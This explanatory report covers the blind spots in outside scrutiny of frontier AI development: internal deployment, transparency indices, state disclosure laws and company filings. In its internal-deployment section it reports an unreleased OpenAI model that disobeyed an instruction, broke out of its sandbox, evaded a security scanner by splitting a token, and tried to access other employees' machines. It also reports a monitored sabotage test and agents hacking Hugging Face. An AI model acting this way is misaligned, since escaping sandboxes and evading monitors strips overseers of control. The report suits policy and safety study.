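# Blind spots of outside scrutiny of frontier AI development

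## How a frontier model is built and who can see each stage

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems at any given time. A handful of mostly American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train them. People outside the companies have good reason to follow the work, since a strong model can find security holes in widely used software or write much of the code for its own successor. Outsiders learn about the work from company documents, tests of the models, insiders, incident reports, contract records and court filings. How much they can learn about a model depends mostly on how far along it is between its first training run and its public release.

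Lawmakers have begun to regulate what developers must disclose as they build and deploy models, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the main statutes. California's SB 53 (September 2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report when they make a new model available to third parties, and send the state confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act (December 2025) imposes nearly the same duties and adds a register of developers and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The European Union's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and its Code of Practice sets out, for companies that sign it, how to assess and report the risks of the strongest models.

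A few outside bodies also test the models themselves. METR, an American research non-profit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and behavior. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, evaluates models for national security risks when companies volunteer them.

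### Training

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, is a convenient model to follow, because OpenAI wrote about almost every stage of it.

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text and other data through a neural network, which picks up broad knowledge of language, code and the world by learning to predict what comes next. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the training data in one sentence, as diverse datasets that the company filtered, partly to reduce personal information.

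Only the developer's staff can watch a pretraining run. New York's law requires developers to register before they develop a frontier model in the state, so officials know who is training a model but not what model it is. Website owners can see a little of the preparation because Anthropic's web crawler identifies itself, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. They can tell when it has fetched a page, but not which model will be trained on it. Any further information comes from the companies. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that it had postponed a stage of pretraining to strengthen safety. OpenAI apparently went further in November 2026 and published figures on its pretraining progress, but the source for that, Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something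 So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026), is weak.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The developer sets the model tasks, a grader scores its attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. OpenAI uses this method to teach its models to work through a problem in a long written chain of thought before they answer. A model can do well in training and still behave badly if the scores miss something the researchers care about, so safety researchers would want to see the records of this stage. These records exist (OpenAI writes that its monitoring system covers all its internal reinforcement learning runs), but they stay inside the company. The outsiders who come closest to them are contract workers. Anthropic, for example, hires such workers through data-work platforms to compare answers and to attack its models in tests.

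The public knows about Astra's reinforcement learning mainly because OpenAI paused it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skill. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to harden its research environments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that a larger run, for future versions of Astra, restarted on August 28. If OpenAI had not disclosed the pause and the restart, outsiders probably could not have detected either.

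### Testing and use inside the company

During training, developers save and test copies of a model, called snapshots or checkpoints. They also keep a "helpful-only" version, without safeguards, to find out what the model can do when it refuses nothing. One product name therefore covers several versions of a model, and a test result means little without knowing which version the tester had.

The most important finding about Astra came out of this stage. On August 7, almost four weeks before release, OpenAI told a news outlet that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. On September 1 the company said that the model met that threshold because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Nobody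 outside OpenAI had the means to reach either conclusion before the company did.

Some third-party evaluators get access before release, often under confidentiality agreements. For Astra they included SecureBio, which tested knowledge of biology, Irregular, which tested hacking, and Gray Swan, which tested whether malicious instructions hidden in web pages or documents could hijack the model. Most readers see their results in OpenAI's own card. Evaluators also have little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists three weeks for METR with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 and three working days for UK AISI with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The European Code calls 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. The list's author, miclchen, compiled it largely with an AI model and only spot-checked it, so the figures are rough. Government testers can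 sometimes publish what they saw. UK AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

Company documents from this stage can include unflattering results. For one test, OpenAI took its employees' unfinished coding sessions, rebuilt the surrounding systems in isolation, and told Astra to finish the coding while secretly sabotaging a safeguard. The model had some success in keeping the company's monitoring system from raising its most urgent alarm. OpenAI published this result, which no outsider could have produced or can now repeat, because the test used the company's private code and conversations.

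The company then deploys the model internally, which means using it inside the company, whether or not the public ever gets it. Kwon and Casper note that an internal system may read private code, launch training runs and direct other AI systems, often with fewer safeguards than a product would have. Before internal use, OpenAI required Astra to pass an alignment test, which checks that the model respects its operators' intentions and limits. OpenAI then gave it to staff as a coding agent under restrictions and widened access later. The card's section on internal deployment doesn't date any of these steps.

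This stage lasts months for each of the major models, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). METR's essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argued that tests timed for public release come too late for some risks, because before release staff can misuse a model, thieves can steal it, and the model itself can misbehave. Companies may also have less and less reason to release their best research tools. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected them to release such models. One interviewee called internal-only use a big risk factor because "there's just less information."

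Regulators see a little of this. California's quarterly summaries cover internal use but omit the underlying test data, and the state has no independent way to check them. Under the European Code, a company must submit a detailed report on a model when it places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, officials mainly receive a high-level description of the company's procedures. Some laws and proposals let officials demand more, but Kwon and Casper point out that officials have to know a system exists before they can ask about it. They contrast this with nuclear power, where the US regulator keeps inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report on the capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance of their internal models,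 partly in public and partly to regulators in private.

### Partners, then everyone

Before general release, or in place of it, a developer may give selected organizations access to a model. Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, largely because of the model's hacking skills. In April 2026 it instead offered the model to organizations that maintain important software, on terms that allow only cybersecurity work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI likewise restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. Partners learn things that no other outsider can, since they run the model on real systems, but the developer picks them and writes the terms. Astra's launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, includes praise from the software firm Cognition, the legal AI company Harvey and the trading firm Jane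 Street, all of which had already tested the model themselves. Their tests went well, but a partner with a poor result would probably not have appeared on the page.

General release makes outside scrutiny much easier. Within days of September 3, any subscriber to ChatGPT's paid plans could use Astra, and any developer could buy a million tokens of input (a token is a fragment of a word) for $10 and test whatever they liked. Anyone who notices something odd can discuss it publicly and check whether it happens again. Thousands of users stumble on faults that nobody thought to look for, researchers run their own benchmarks, and reporters write about both.

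Rivals have a commercial reason to examine each other's models closely. OpenAI ran Anthropic's Claude models on a medical benchmark and published their scores beside those of its newly released model, Astra. It could do this because Anthropic had put the Claude models on sale. OpenAI's launch page also includes results from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking, where Astra scores 61.2, behind three Claude models, the best of which scores 65.7. OpenAI could have left out this ranking, but readers would have found it anyway.

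Before release, almost everyone with access works for the developer or has accepted its terms, and the evidence is on the developer's machines, so outsiders see little of the earlier stages. Information does occasionally get out, but only by chance, and nobody can plan an investigation around it. Kwon and Casper therefore go slightly too far when they write that internal deployment generates no external signals at all. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 internal models of the AI company xAI, according to AI Frontiers. In November 2026 a mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with a research version of Claude, and Exame reports that communities of specialists in computer-checked mathematics said they had verified it. An outsider can examine the proof line by line and still not know what else that version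 can do, or who uses it for what.

Even after release, outsiders cannot check everything about a model. The public version of Astra refuses to write working exploits, so ordinary customers cannot check the claim that it has critical hacking skills, which rests on tests without the production safeguards. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.2 as available to everyone and Claude Mythos 5.2 as available to organizations that Anthropic has verified. Mythos has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, so tests of Fable give only a partial view of it.

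### Structural blind spots

A structural blind spot is something outsiders normally learn about only if the company, the state or an insider chooses to tell them. A fact that simply hasn't been reported yet has left traces that outsiders can find, so a diligent person with enough time could uncover it without anyone's permission.

The first internal use of Claude Mythos Preview fell in a structural blind spot, because no customer or rival could have worked out when it happened. Anthropic made an early version available to its staff on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. It disclosed that date six weeks later, in the system card published on April 7. Anthropic says it had never before published a system card for a model it did not make generally available, so under its earlier practice the date might have stayed inside the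 company.

Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, found the name GPT-6.2 Astra in their own usage statistics before OpenAI announced the model, according to *Lộ diện dấu vết hai mô hình AI mới*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức. One account's statistics for October 26 to November 1 attributed 19.8% of its requests to the model, which OpenAI released on November 17. Such finds need checking, because the same article reports that files supposedly from the training of a new Claude model turned out to be fake.

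Five blind spots matter most for frontier AI.

| Blind spot | What outsiders want to know | Routes of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Which models staff use, for what, and under which safeguards | Company documents, insiders |
| Unreleased capabilities | How far the best private model is ahead of the best public one | Company documents, insiders, tests of the model if it later comes out |
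| Confidential evaluations | What outside testers saw and could not publish | Company documents, evaluators' reports on their tests, insiders |
| Security incidents | Break-ins, thefts and models that escape their test environments | Incident reports, company documents, insiders |
| Government work | What agencies buy and how they use it | Contract records, court filings, insiders, all within the limits of classification (the legal restriction of information to people with clearance) |

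Insiders have access to every stage, but their claims are often the hardest to check. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* for the claim that the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. With that many sources, the worry is probably sincere and common among the people she reached. Whether it is justified depends on how the unreleased models behave, which her readers cannot test.

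## Are companies disclosing less? What transparency surveys measure

Outsiders rely on company documents for four of the five blind spots, so if companies publish less, every other kind of scrutiny gets harder. The best-known attempt to measure this is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford and other US universities have published three times. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude.) The average score was 58 out of 100 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025. Some companies withdrew information between those years, but the researchers also rewrote most of the questions, so the fall in the average probably exaggerates how much disclosure declined.

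### How the index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about what a company makes public. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern how a model is made (its data, computing power and cost), 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use after release. Each indicator is worth one point.

For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked each of 23 companies to report on its flagship model. Seven did, among them Google, OpenAI and Meta. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the team searched public documents with the help of an AI agent. Two team members independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion.

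Each company then saw its draft scores and could respond. Many met with the team or exchanged long emails with it, and the average company gained 9.7 points in this phase. The team acknowledges that a company's score therefore depends partly on how much work it puts into responding.

| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 | 54 |
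| May 2024 | 14 | Companies' own reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies' own reports, public documents for the other six | 40.7 | 95 |

The first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gave its highest scores, from 47 to 54, to Meta, Hugging Face, OpenAI and Stability AI, and its lowest, 12, to Amazon. By 2025 the leaders were IBM, with 95, and two smaller developers, Writer and AI21 Labs. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba scored between 26 and 46. Mistral came below them, and xAI and Midjourney got 14 each.

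### Does the decline survive the new questions?

Much of the rise between the first two editions came from a change of method. When Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2024, they kept the 100 indicators but asked companies to write their own reports. In these reports, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

For 2025 the team kept only 9 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 from old ones and wrote 55 new ones. Some became harder to satisfy. For example, a company could once earn a point with any clear description of several capabilities, even one as vague as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for after pretraining. The team also included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and all three scored well below the previous year's average.

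Among companies that appear in both editions, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6. Those losses are smaller than what an average company gained by answering the team's emails, so they are little evidence of reduced disclosure. Mistral lost 37 points, but it wrote its own report in 2024 and did not in 2025, which may account for part of the drop. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14, even though both wrote their own reports both times. Their drops are stronger evidence of reduced disclosure, although the new questions may account for some of the lost points.

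The clearest evidence that companies are disclosing less is information that a company published one year and left out the next. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024, but none of them in 2025. Fewer companies than before describe the stages of training and the purpose of each. Companies did disclose less in 2025, and Meta probably cut back the most among the big American developers, but the 17-point fall in the average score is not a reliable measure of the overall decline.

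The index also doesn't cover developments after May 2025. Its 2025 scores describe the flagship models of that month: Claude 4, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported these scores as the latest results in October 2026.

### What one point means

On one indicator, a company gets a point for disclosing how much energy it used to build its model, and only a company that stays silent gets no point. A company can publish a figure in kilowatt-hours or, if it rents its computers, state that only its cloud provider, which it names, has the figure. A company whose contract forbids it to publish the figure usually gets the point too if it explains the restriction clearly.

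Three companies could therefore earn this point while readers learn the energy use of only one model. The rule is reasonable for an index that grades developers, since a developer can't publish information it doesn't have. But the published figure comes from the company itself, and the team's method doesn't include checking it against a meter or an electricity bill.

The indicator most relevant to safety is whether a company tested its model for risks before release and published the results at release. Four of the 13 companies earned that point in 2025: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. The point does not depend on how thorough the tests were. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an independent analyst who had read OpenAI's published biology tests for an earlier model, o1-preview. The analyst could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's definition of high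 risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

The index also scores one released model per company, which leaves out unreleased models. It addresses the other blind spots more directly, with questions about major security incidents, the five largest government contracts and which outside bodies tested the model before release.

Surveying companies about what they disclose can lead them to disclose more. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier scorecard by Wang and colleagues on whether companies had kept their voluntary promises to the Biden White House. One promise was to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Of 16 companies that signed, 11 had published nothing about this by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections. The two groups of companies differ, and Wan and colleagues add that some companies disclosed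 their measures because they were asked about them for the index.

### Late and missing system cards

The companies had also promised the White House to publish reports for all significant new public models. In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Transformer noted that the promise arguably set no deadline, so Google may not have broken it. Until Google published the results, outsiders did not know whether it had tested the model for safety. OpenAI did not lose the index's point for timely risk results over the missing GPT-4.1 card, because the team was scoring o3.

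The leading companies now seem to do better, at least on this narrow point. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview both have system cards, and the AI blogger thezvi mentions in *AI #196* having reviewed the card for OpenAI's November 2026 releases, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. A large developer that skipped such a report could now be violating California's SB 53. Companies still largely decide how much a card contains.

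### The case for secrecy

The security argument for disclosing less is partly about theft. Anthropic warns in its stock-market prospectus that foreign states could break into its systems and that spies could get jobs at the company under false identities, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Publishing more about a company's defenses might help such people. Some test results are also hazardous to publish, because a full account of how a model helped design a biological weapon would help a reader design one.

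Companies may also have financial reasons to disclose less. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies treat their computing power as an advantage over rivals and prefer not to describe it. They also point to lawsuits. Authors and publishers can use a description of training data in a copyright case (Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion), and people harmed by a model could use published risk results against the company that made it. Some of the companies that refused to take part in the 2025 index gave more ordinary reasons. One said it was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

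Critics accept only part of this argument. Transformer argues that if a model can explain new routes to a biological weapon, biosecurity experts and officials need to know immediately. A company could tell them privately, so hazardous knowledge is a good reason to withhold details from the public but a poor reason to withhold them from the government. Wan and colleagues observe that Anthropic and Google cite security when they decline to answer other questions, yet both publish enough about how they protect their weights from theft to earn that point.

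Wan and colleagues also argue that secrecy is largely a choice, because IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing how it built its model. But IBM is a weak comparison for a frontier developer. It gives away its model's weights, so nobody needs to steal them, and it spent only about $10 million on the model. Google is a better comparison because it faces much the same rivals, spies and copyright claims as OpenAI. It earned a third of the points for disclosing how it acquires training data, while OpenAI earned 8%.

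Outsiders have trouble judging a company's claim that it withheld information for security, because only the company knows what it withheld. Anthropic's redactions of a METR report raise the same difficulty. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework." A reader of the article replied that calls for transparency had become a mantra, and that the hard part was finding ways to share test results without leaking them to rivals or hostile states. That seems right, and counting published facts can't settle how to share results safely.

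### OpenAI's pretraining figures

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported a measure of how well the company's models have learned from pretraining, going back to GPT-3.5. No transparency index had covered these figures. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that developers usually treat such figures as trade secrets and that other companies' figures are not available.

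The measure is log-perplexity, also known as cross-entropy loss. OpenAI runs a model through text that it held back from training and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens, the score is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

Lower scores are better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, or 47%. He expects further major capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

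The graph showed outsiders how pretraining had progressed, which they could not have worked out from the products because a product's abilities come from pretraining and later training together. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the graph as showing almost no difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were nearly three years apart. Progress over that period came mostly from later training. Pretraining improved quickly from GPT-5.3 on, and the graph includes a further gain for an internal model beyond GPT-6.2. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation.

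Nobody outside OpenAI can check the scores, because the test text is the company's own code. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could affect any score measured per token because such scores depend on token length. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. Pachocki himself says that it is difficult to compare companies that use different data, and that the measure misses gains from chain-of-thought reasoning.

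OpenAI published the numbers to persuade the industry to agree on common limits to development, and it chose what to measure and when to publish. Even so, Pachocki acknowledges that the numbers give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, and a company that only wanted good publicity could have released something less useful to competitors.

### What a stock-market listing brings out

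A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a prospectus, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The prospectus must describe the company's finances and the risks to investors, who can sue over false statements. Anthropic announced on June 1, 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft. The public version followed 21 weeks later, on October 26. Companies can keep a draft private for a long time, but must publish it at least 15 days before they start pitching the shares to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

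In the 2025 index, Anthropic earned none of the nine points for computing power, not even the one for naming its cloud provider. Its prospectus disclosed much more, including contracts worth $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. An amended filing on November 2 put Anthropic's total commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports these totals, and also that the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote and a trust elects four of the seven directors. The totals don't show how much Anthropic spent on any one model, or on models that only its staff use.

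The prospectus is less useful on safety. Anthropic devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages in the filing of SpaceX, another AI developer, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The prospectus warns that models might resist shutdown, or improve faster than the company can evaluate them. But warnings about what might happen and hurt the business are not evidence of how today's models behave. After a close reading, thezvi concluded that Anthropic plays down the danger and mentions existential risk only briefly. He also found that many financial figures in the first public version were blank.

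Before a company lists its shares, reporters can learn about it from documents filed by its customers, suppliers and investors, which anyone can search by name in EDGAR, the SEC's public database. The advisory firm capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, counted 999 filings that named Anthropic between January 1 and July 17, 2026, all before Anthropic's own prospectus was public. A competitor's prospectus had already disclosed Anthropic's largest known contract, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, Augment's analysis for investors. OpenAI has not listed its shares, so other companies' filings are, for now, the closest substitute outsiders have for an OpenAI prospectus.

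## Internal deployment: what companies and regulators' filings reveal

Customers of a frontier AI company use its models through an interface that filters and logs their requests. The company's own staff often work with fewer safeguards and wider permissions, and may also be able to rewrite the standing instructions that shape a model's behavior. According to Kwon and Casper, companies accept the extra risk because they know who the users are, they control the environment, and a model with fewer restrictions is more useful for research.

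Internal models also change more often. A company that sells a model has to keep it fairly stable, because customers build their own software around it. Inside the company, staff can train a model further on private code, give it new tools and make variants of it for different jobs. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. By March it may be much more capable, although no single adjustment looked important.

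Companies use internal models partly to build the next model. Internal models write and debug training code, generate training data and help monitor other models. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how a model could damage this work without attacking anything, by fudging a few experimental results or steering researchers toward ideas that lead nowhere. Staff would have trouble noticing, because nobody knows the right answer to a research question in advance.

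### The argument for watching internal use

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues argued that the most advanced AI systems will run first inside the companies that build them, and that some may never be released. Their reasoning is mainly economic. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers. If a model can do part of their job, the company can build a better model sooner, and that model can do even more of the job. As this repeats, the leading company pulls further ahead, so it may prefer to keep its best model to itself.

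Stix and colleagues see two main dangers in internal deployment. A model that secretly pursues its own goals could end up doing research on its successors, or even on safety, and gather resources while nobody outside the company can notice. The company itself could also gain enough economic and political power to threaten democratic government before the public knows what it has built. The researchers recommend that companies test for secret goals before staff start using a model, limit who can use it, set up a board to oversee internal use, and give the relevant government agencies a system card when internal use begins. They suggest that governments could offer help with energy and security in return.

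Companies have not yet withdrawn from the market as this argument implies they would. OpenAI has kept releasing new flagship models, and Anthropic mainly cited the risk of hacking when it held back Claude Mythos Preview. The argument about secrecy has held up better. Stix and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that no public evidence showed how well companies supervised their internal models, and most of the evidence since then has come from the companies.

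### Two definitions

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and Kwon and Casper use nearly the same words. Charnock and colleagues reject this definition. They count a model as internally deployed if the company uses it for privileged tasks, meaning work that shapes the company's own AI research or core systems, even if customers can use the model too.

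OpenAI's researchers, for example, used its coding tool Codex to monitor and debug the training of a new Codex model. If the version they used was already on sale, Stix and colleagues' definition excludes this use, even though a mistake could have affected the new model. The definition would also stop covering a model on the day of its release, even if the company used it exactly as before.

Charnock and colleagues' definition has a different gap. Suppose a social media company builds a model that only its staff can use and has it read users' private messages to work out what keeps them online. Kwon and Casper count this as high-stakes internal deployment, but Charnock and colleagues would not, because the model does no AI research and doesn't maintain the company's core AI systems. Charnock and colleagues reply that a model available only to its developer will very likely do some privileged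 work too. That is plausible for OpenAI or Anthropic, but less so for a company with a large business outside AI.

California's SB 53 avoids both problems, perhaps by accident. It refers simply to "internal use" of a company's frontier models, which covers released and unreleased models and any kind of task.

### What companies say about their own automation

Some developers publish figures on how much of their work their models do. Each company chooses its own measure and does its own counting, so even figures from the same company can be hard to compare. In January 2026 Kwon and Casper cited a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's code. In June Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80% of it, according to Transformer. The models were improving during this period, so Claude's share probably didn't fall. More likely, Anthropic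 counted different things each time. For example, one figure might cover all the code staff produce and the other only the code they adopt.

A high share of AI-written code also doesn't mean research has sped up by the same amount. A model can write most of a program while a person decides what to build and checks the result, or while nobody checks it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic tried to measure research more directly. It estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic chose the definition of leading, which includes work under human supervision, and used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic has also reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average.

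Transformer reports that OpenAI disclosed a hundredfold increase over six months in the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, but readers can't tell from the growth rate whether it ended near 1% or near 100%.

These figures are most useful for showing trends, when a company repeats the same measurement. They are weak evidence about safety, because a company could report any of them without revealing what its models may do unsupervised.

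### The model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, is the fullest public account of an internal deployment going wrong. It concerns an unreleased general-purpose model that OpenAI designed to work alone for very long periods. In May, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

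OpenAI let some of its staff use the model and monitored what it did. Earlier models gave up when they hit the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment that keeps a model away from other systems. The new one often kept trying. In one test it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a better way to lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment in training) toward the end of a run. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The contest's own instructions tell participants to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed those, spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one, and posted its work publicly as pull request 287. (A pull request is a proposal to change a project's code.)

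On another task, the model found that other systems had already submitted successful solutions. These were private, but the model tried to get them from the computer that ran the evaluation. A security scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so that the scanner never received the whole string. In its comments to the user, the model wrote that it was getting around the scanner.

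OpenAI paused internal use because of incidents like these. It built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that tracks each session as a whole and can stop it, because a series of steps can be harmful even when each step looks acceptable. Then it restored limited access. By July 20 the model had been back in use for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the new safeguards.

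OpenAI's account makes it hard to judge how well those safeguards work. The company replayed a small set of the earlier situations and reports that the new system caught "considerably more" of the bad behavior, but it gives no number. It rated everything the system missed as low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to log into computers assigned to other employees without a good reason. In another, it issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop on its machine, which failed only because it timed out. An outside reviewer might have rated these cases as more severe.

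Before July 20, outsiders could have found one important trace, the public pull request. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect had entered in the contest. A rival's model was therefore building on the escaped work before the public knew about the escape. But contestants who read the code could not tell from it that OpenAI's model had disobeyed an instruction or broken out of a sandbox. They had no comparable trace of the attempt to get the private solutions, or of the pause.

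OpenAI doesn't say when the pause began, how long it lasted or how many employees had access. Transformer calculated that at least ten weeks passed between the GitHub incident and its disclosure, which means the incident happened no later than about May 11. OpenAI announced the geometry result roughly two months before July 20, so it probably already knew about the escape by then. Transformer notes that the announcement didn't mention any misbehavior.

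No law required OpenAI to pause the model. An employee who writes online as Roon described it as a well-loved system and said that taking it away slowed the company's own work. OpenAI stood to gain from the disclosure, because the story supports its policy of giving a few people access first and fixing what goes wrong, but it also published details that were embarrassing to the company. A day later, it disclosed that other internal models had broken into Hugging Face.

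### What companies must file

California and New York require safety frameworks and confidential summaries from large frontier developers, and both documents must address catastrophic risk from internal use. A large frontier developer is a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Catastrophic risk means a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control.

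| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Same as California | Placing a model on the market, or a material change afterward |
| Content | A summary of the assessment | Same as California | A detailed report on the model, including its use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models |
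| Frequency | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Every three months, or another schedule that the regulator accepts | With each new model, plus updates |
| Who may read it | Staff of the Office of Emergency Services who need to know | Authorized staff of the Department of Financial Services, and other government bodies it chooses | The European AI Office |

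Companies file in California through a secure web portal, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page on the law by Cal OES, the state's emergency office. Journalists can't get the filings with a public records request because the law explicitly exempts them, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute. New York's law has an explicit exemption too. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made internal risk assessments public. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the removal of this requirement among the bill's amendments, and Transformer attributes the removal to fierce opposition from companies.

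One California official, an AI science advisor, reviews the summaries. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, which sponsored the bill, told Transformer that outsiders can't know what companies write in them. Transformer concludes that oversight is strictly voluntary, because neither the advisor nor the governor can order a company to change anything. This slightly overstates the case, since a company must follow its own published framework and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking either rule. But the company writes the framework, statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt, and $1 million is very little for a business of this size.

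### Testing the rules against three gaps

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps that can let internal models escape oversight: a law's scope may be unclear, its checks may be too infrequent for a system that keeps changing, and officials may lack the information to know what to examine. They published in January 2026, before the final text of New York's law and a new Illinois law.

Kwon and Casper's main complaint about the scope of both American laws is that companies must review risks before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. New York's final text still doesn't define it. The omission matters less for the filings than they suggest, because the duty to send summaries covers any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, whether or not that use is extensive. The more serious weakness is that a company has to summarize only the assessments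 it has made, and its own framework largely determines when it makes one.

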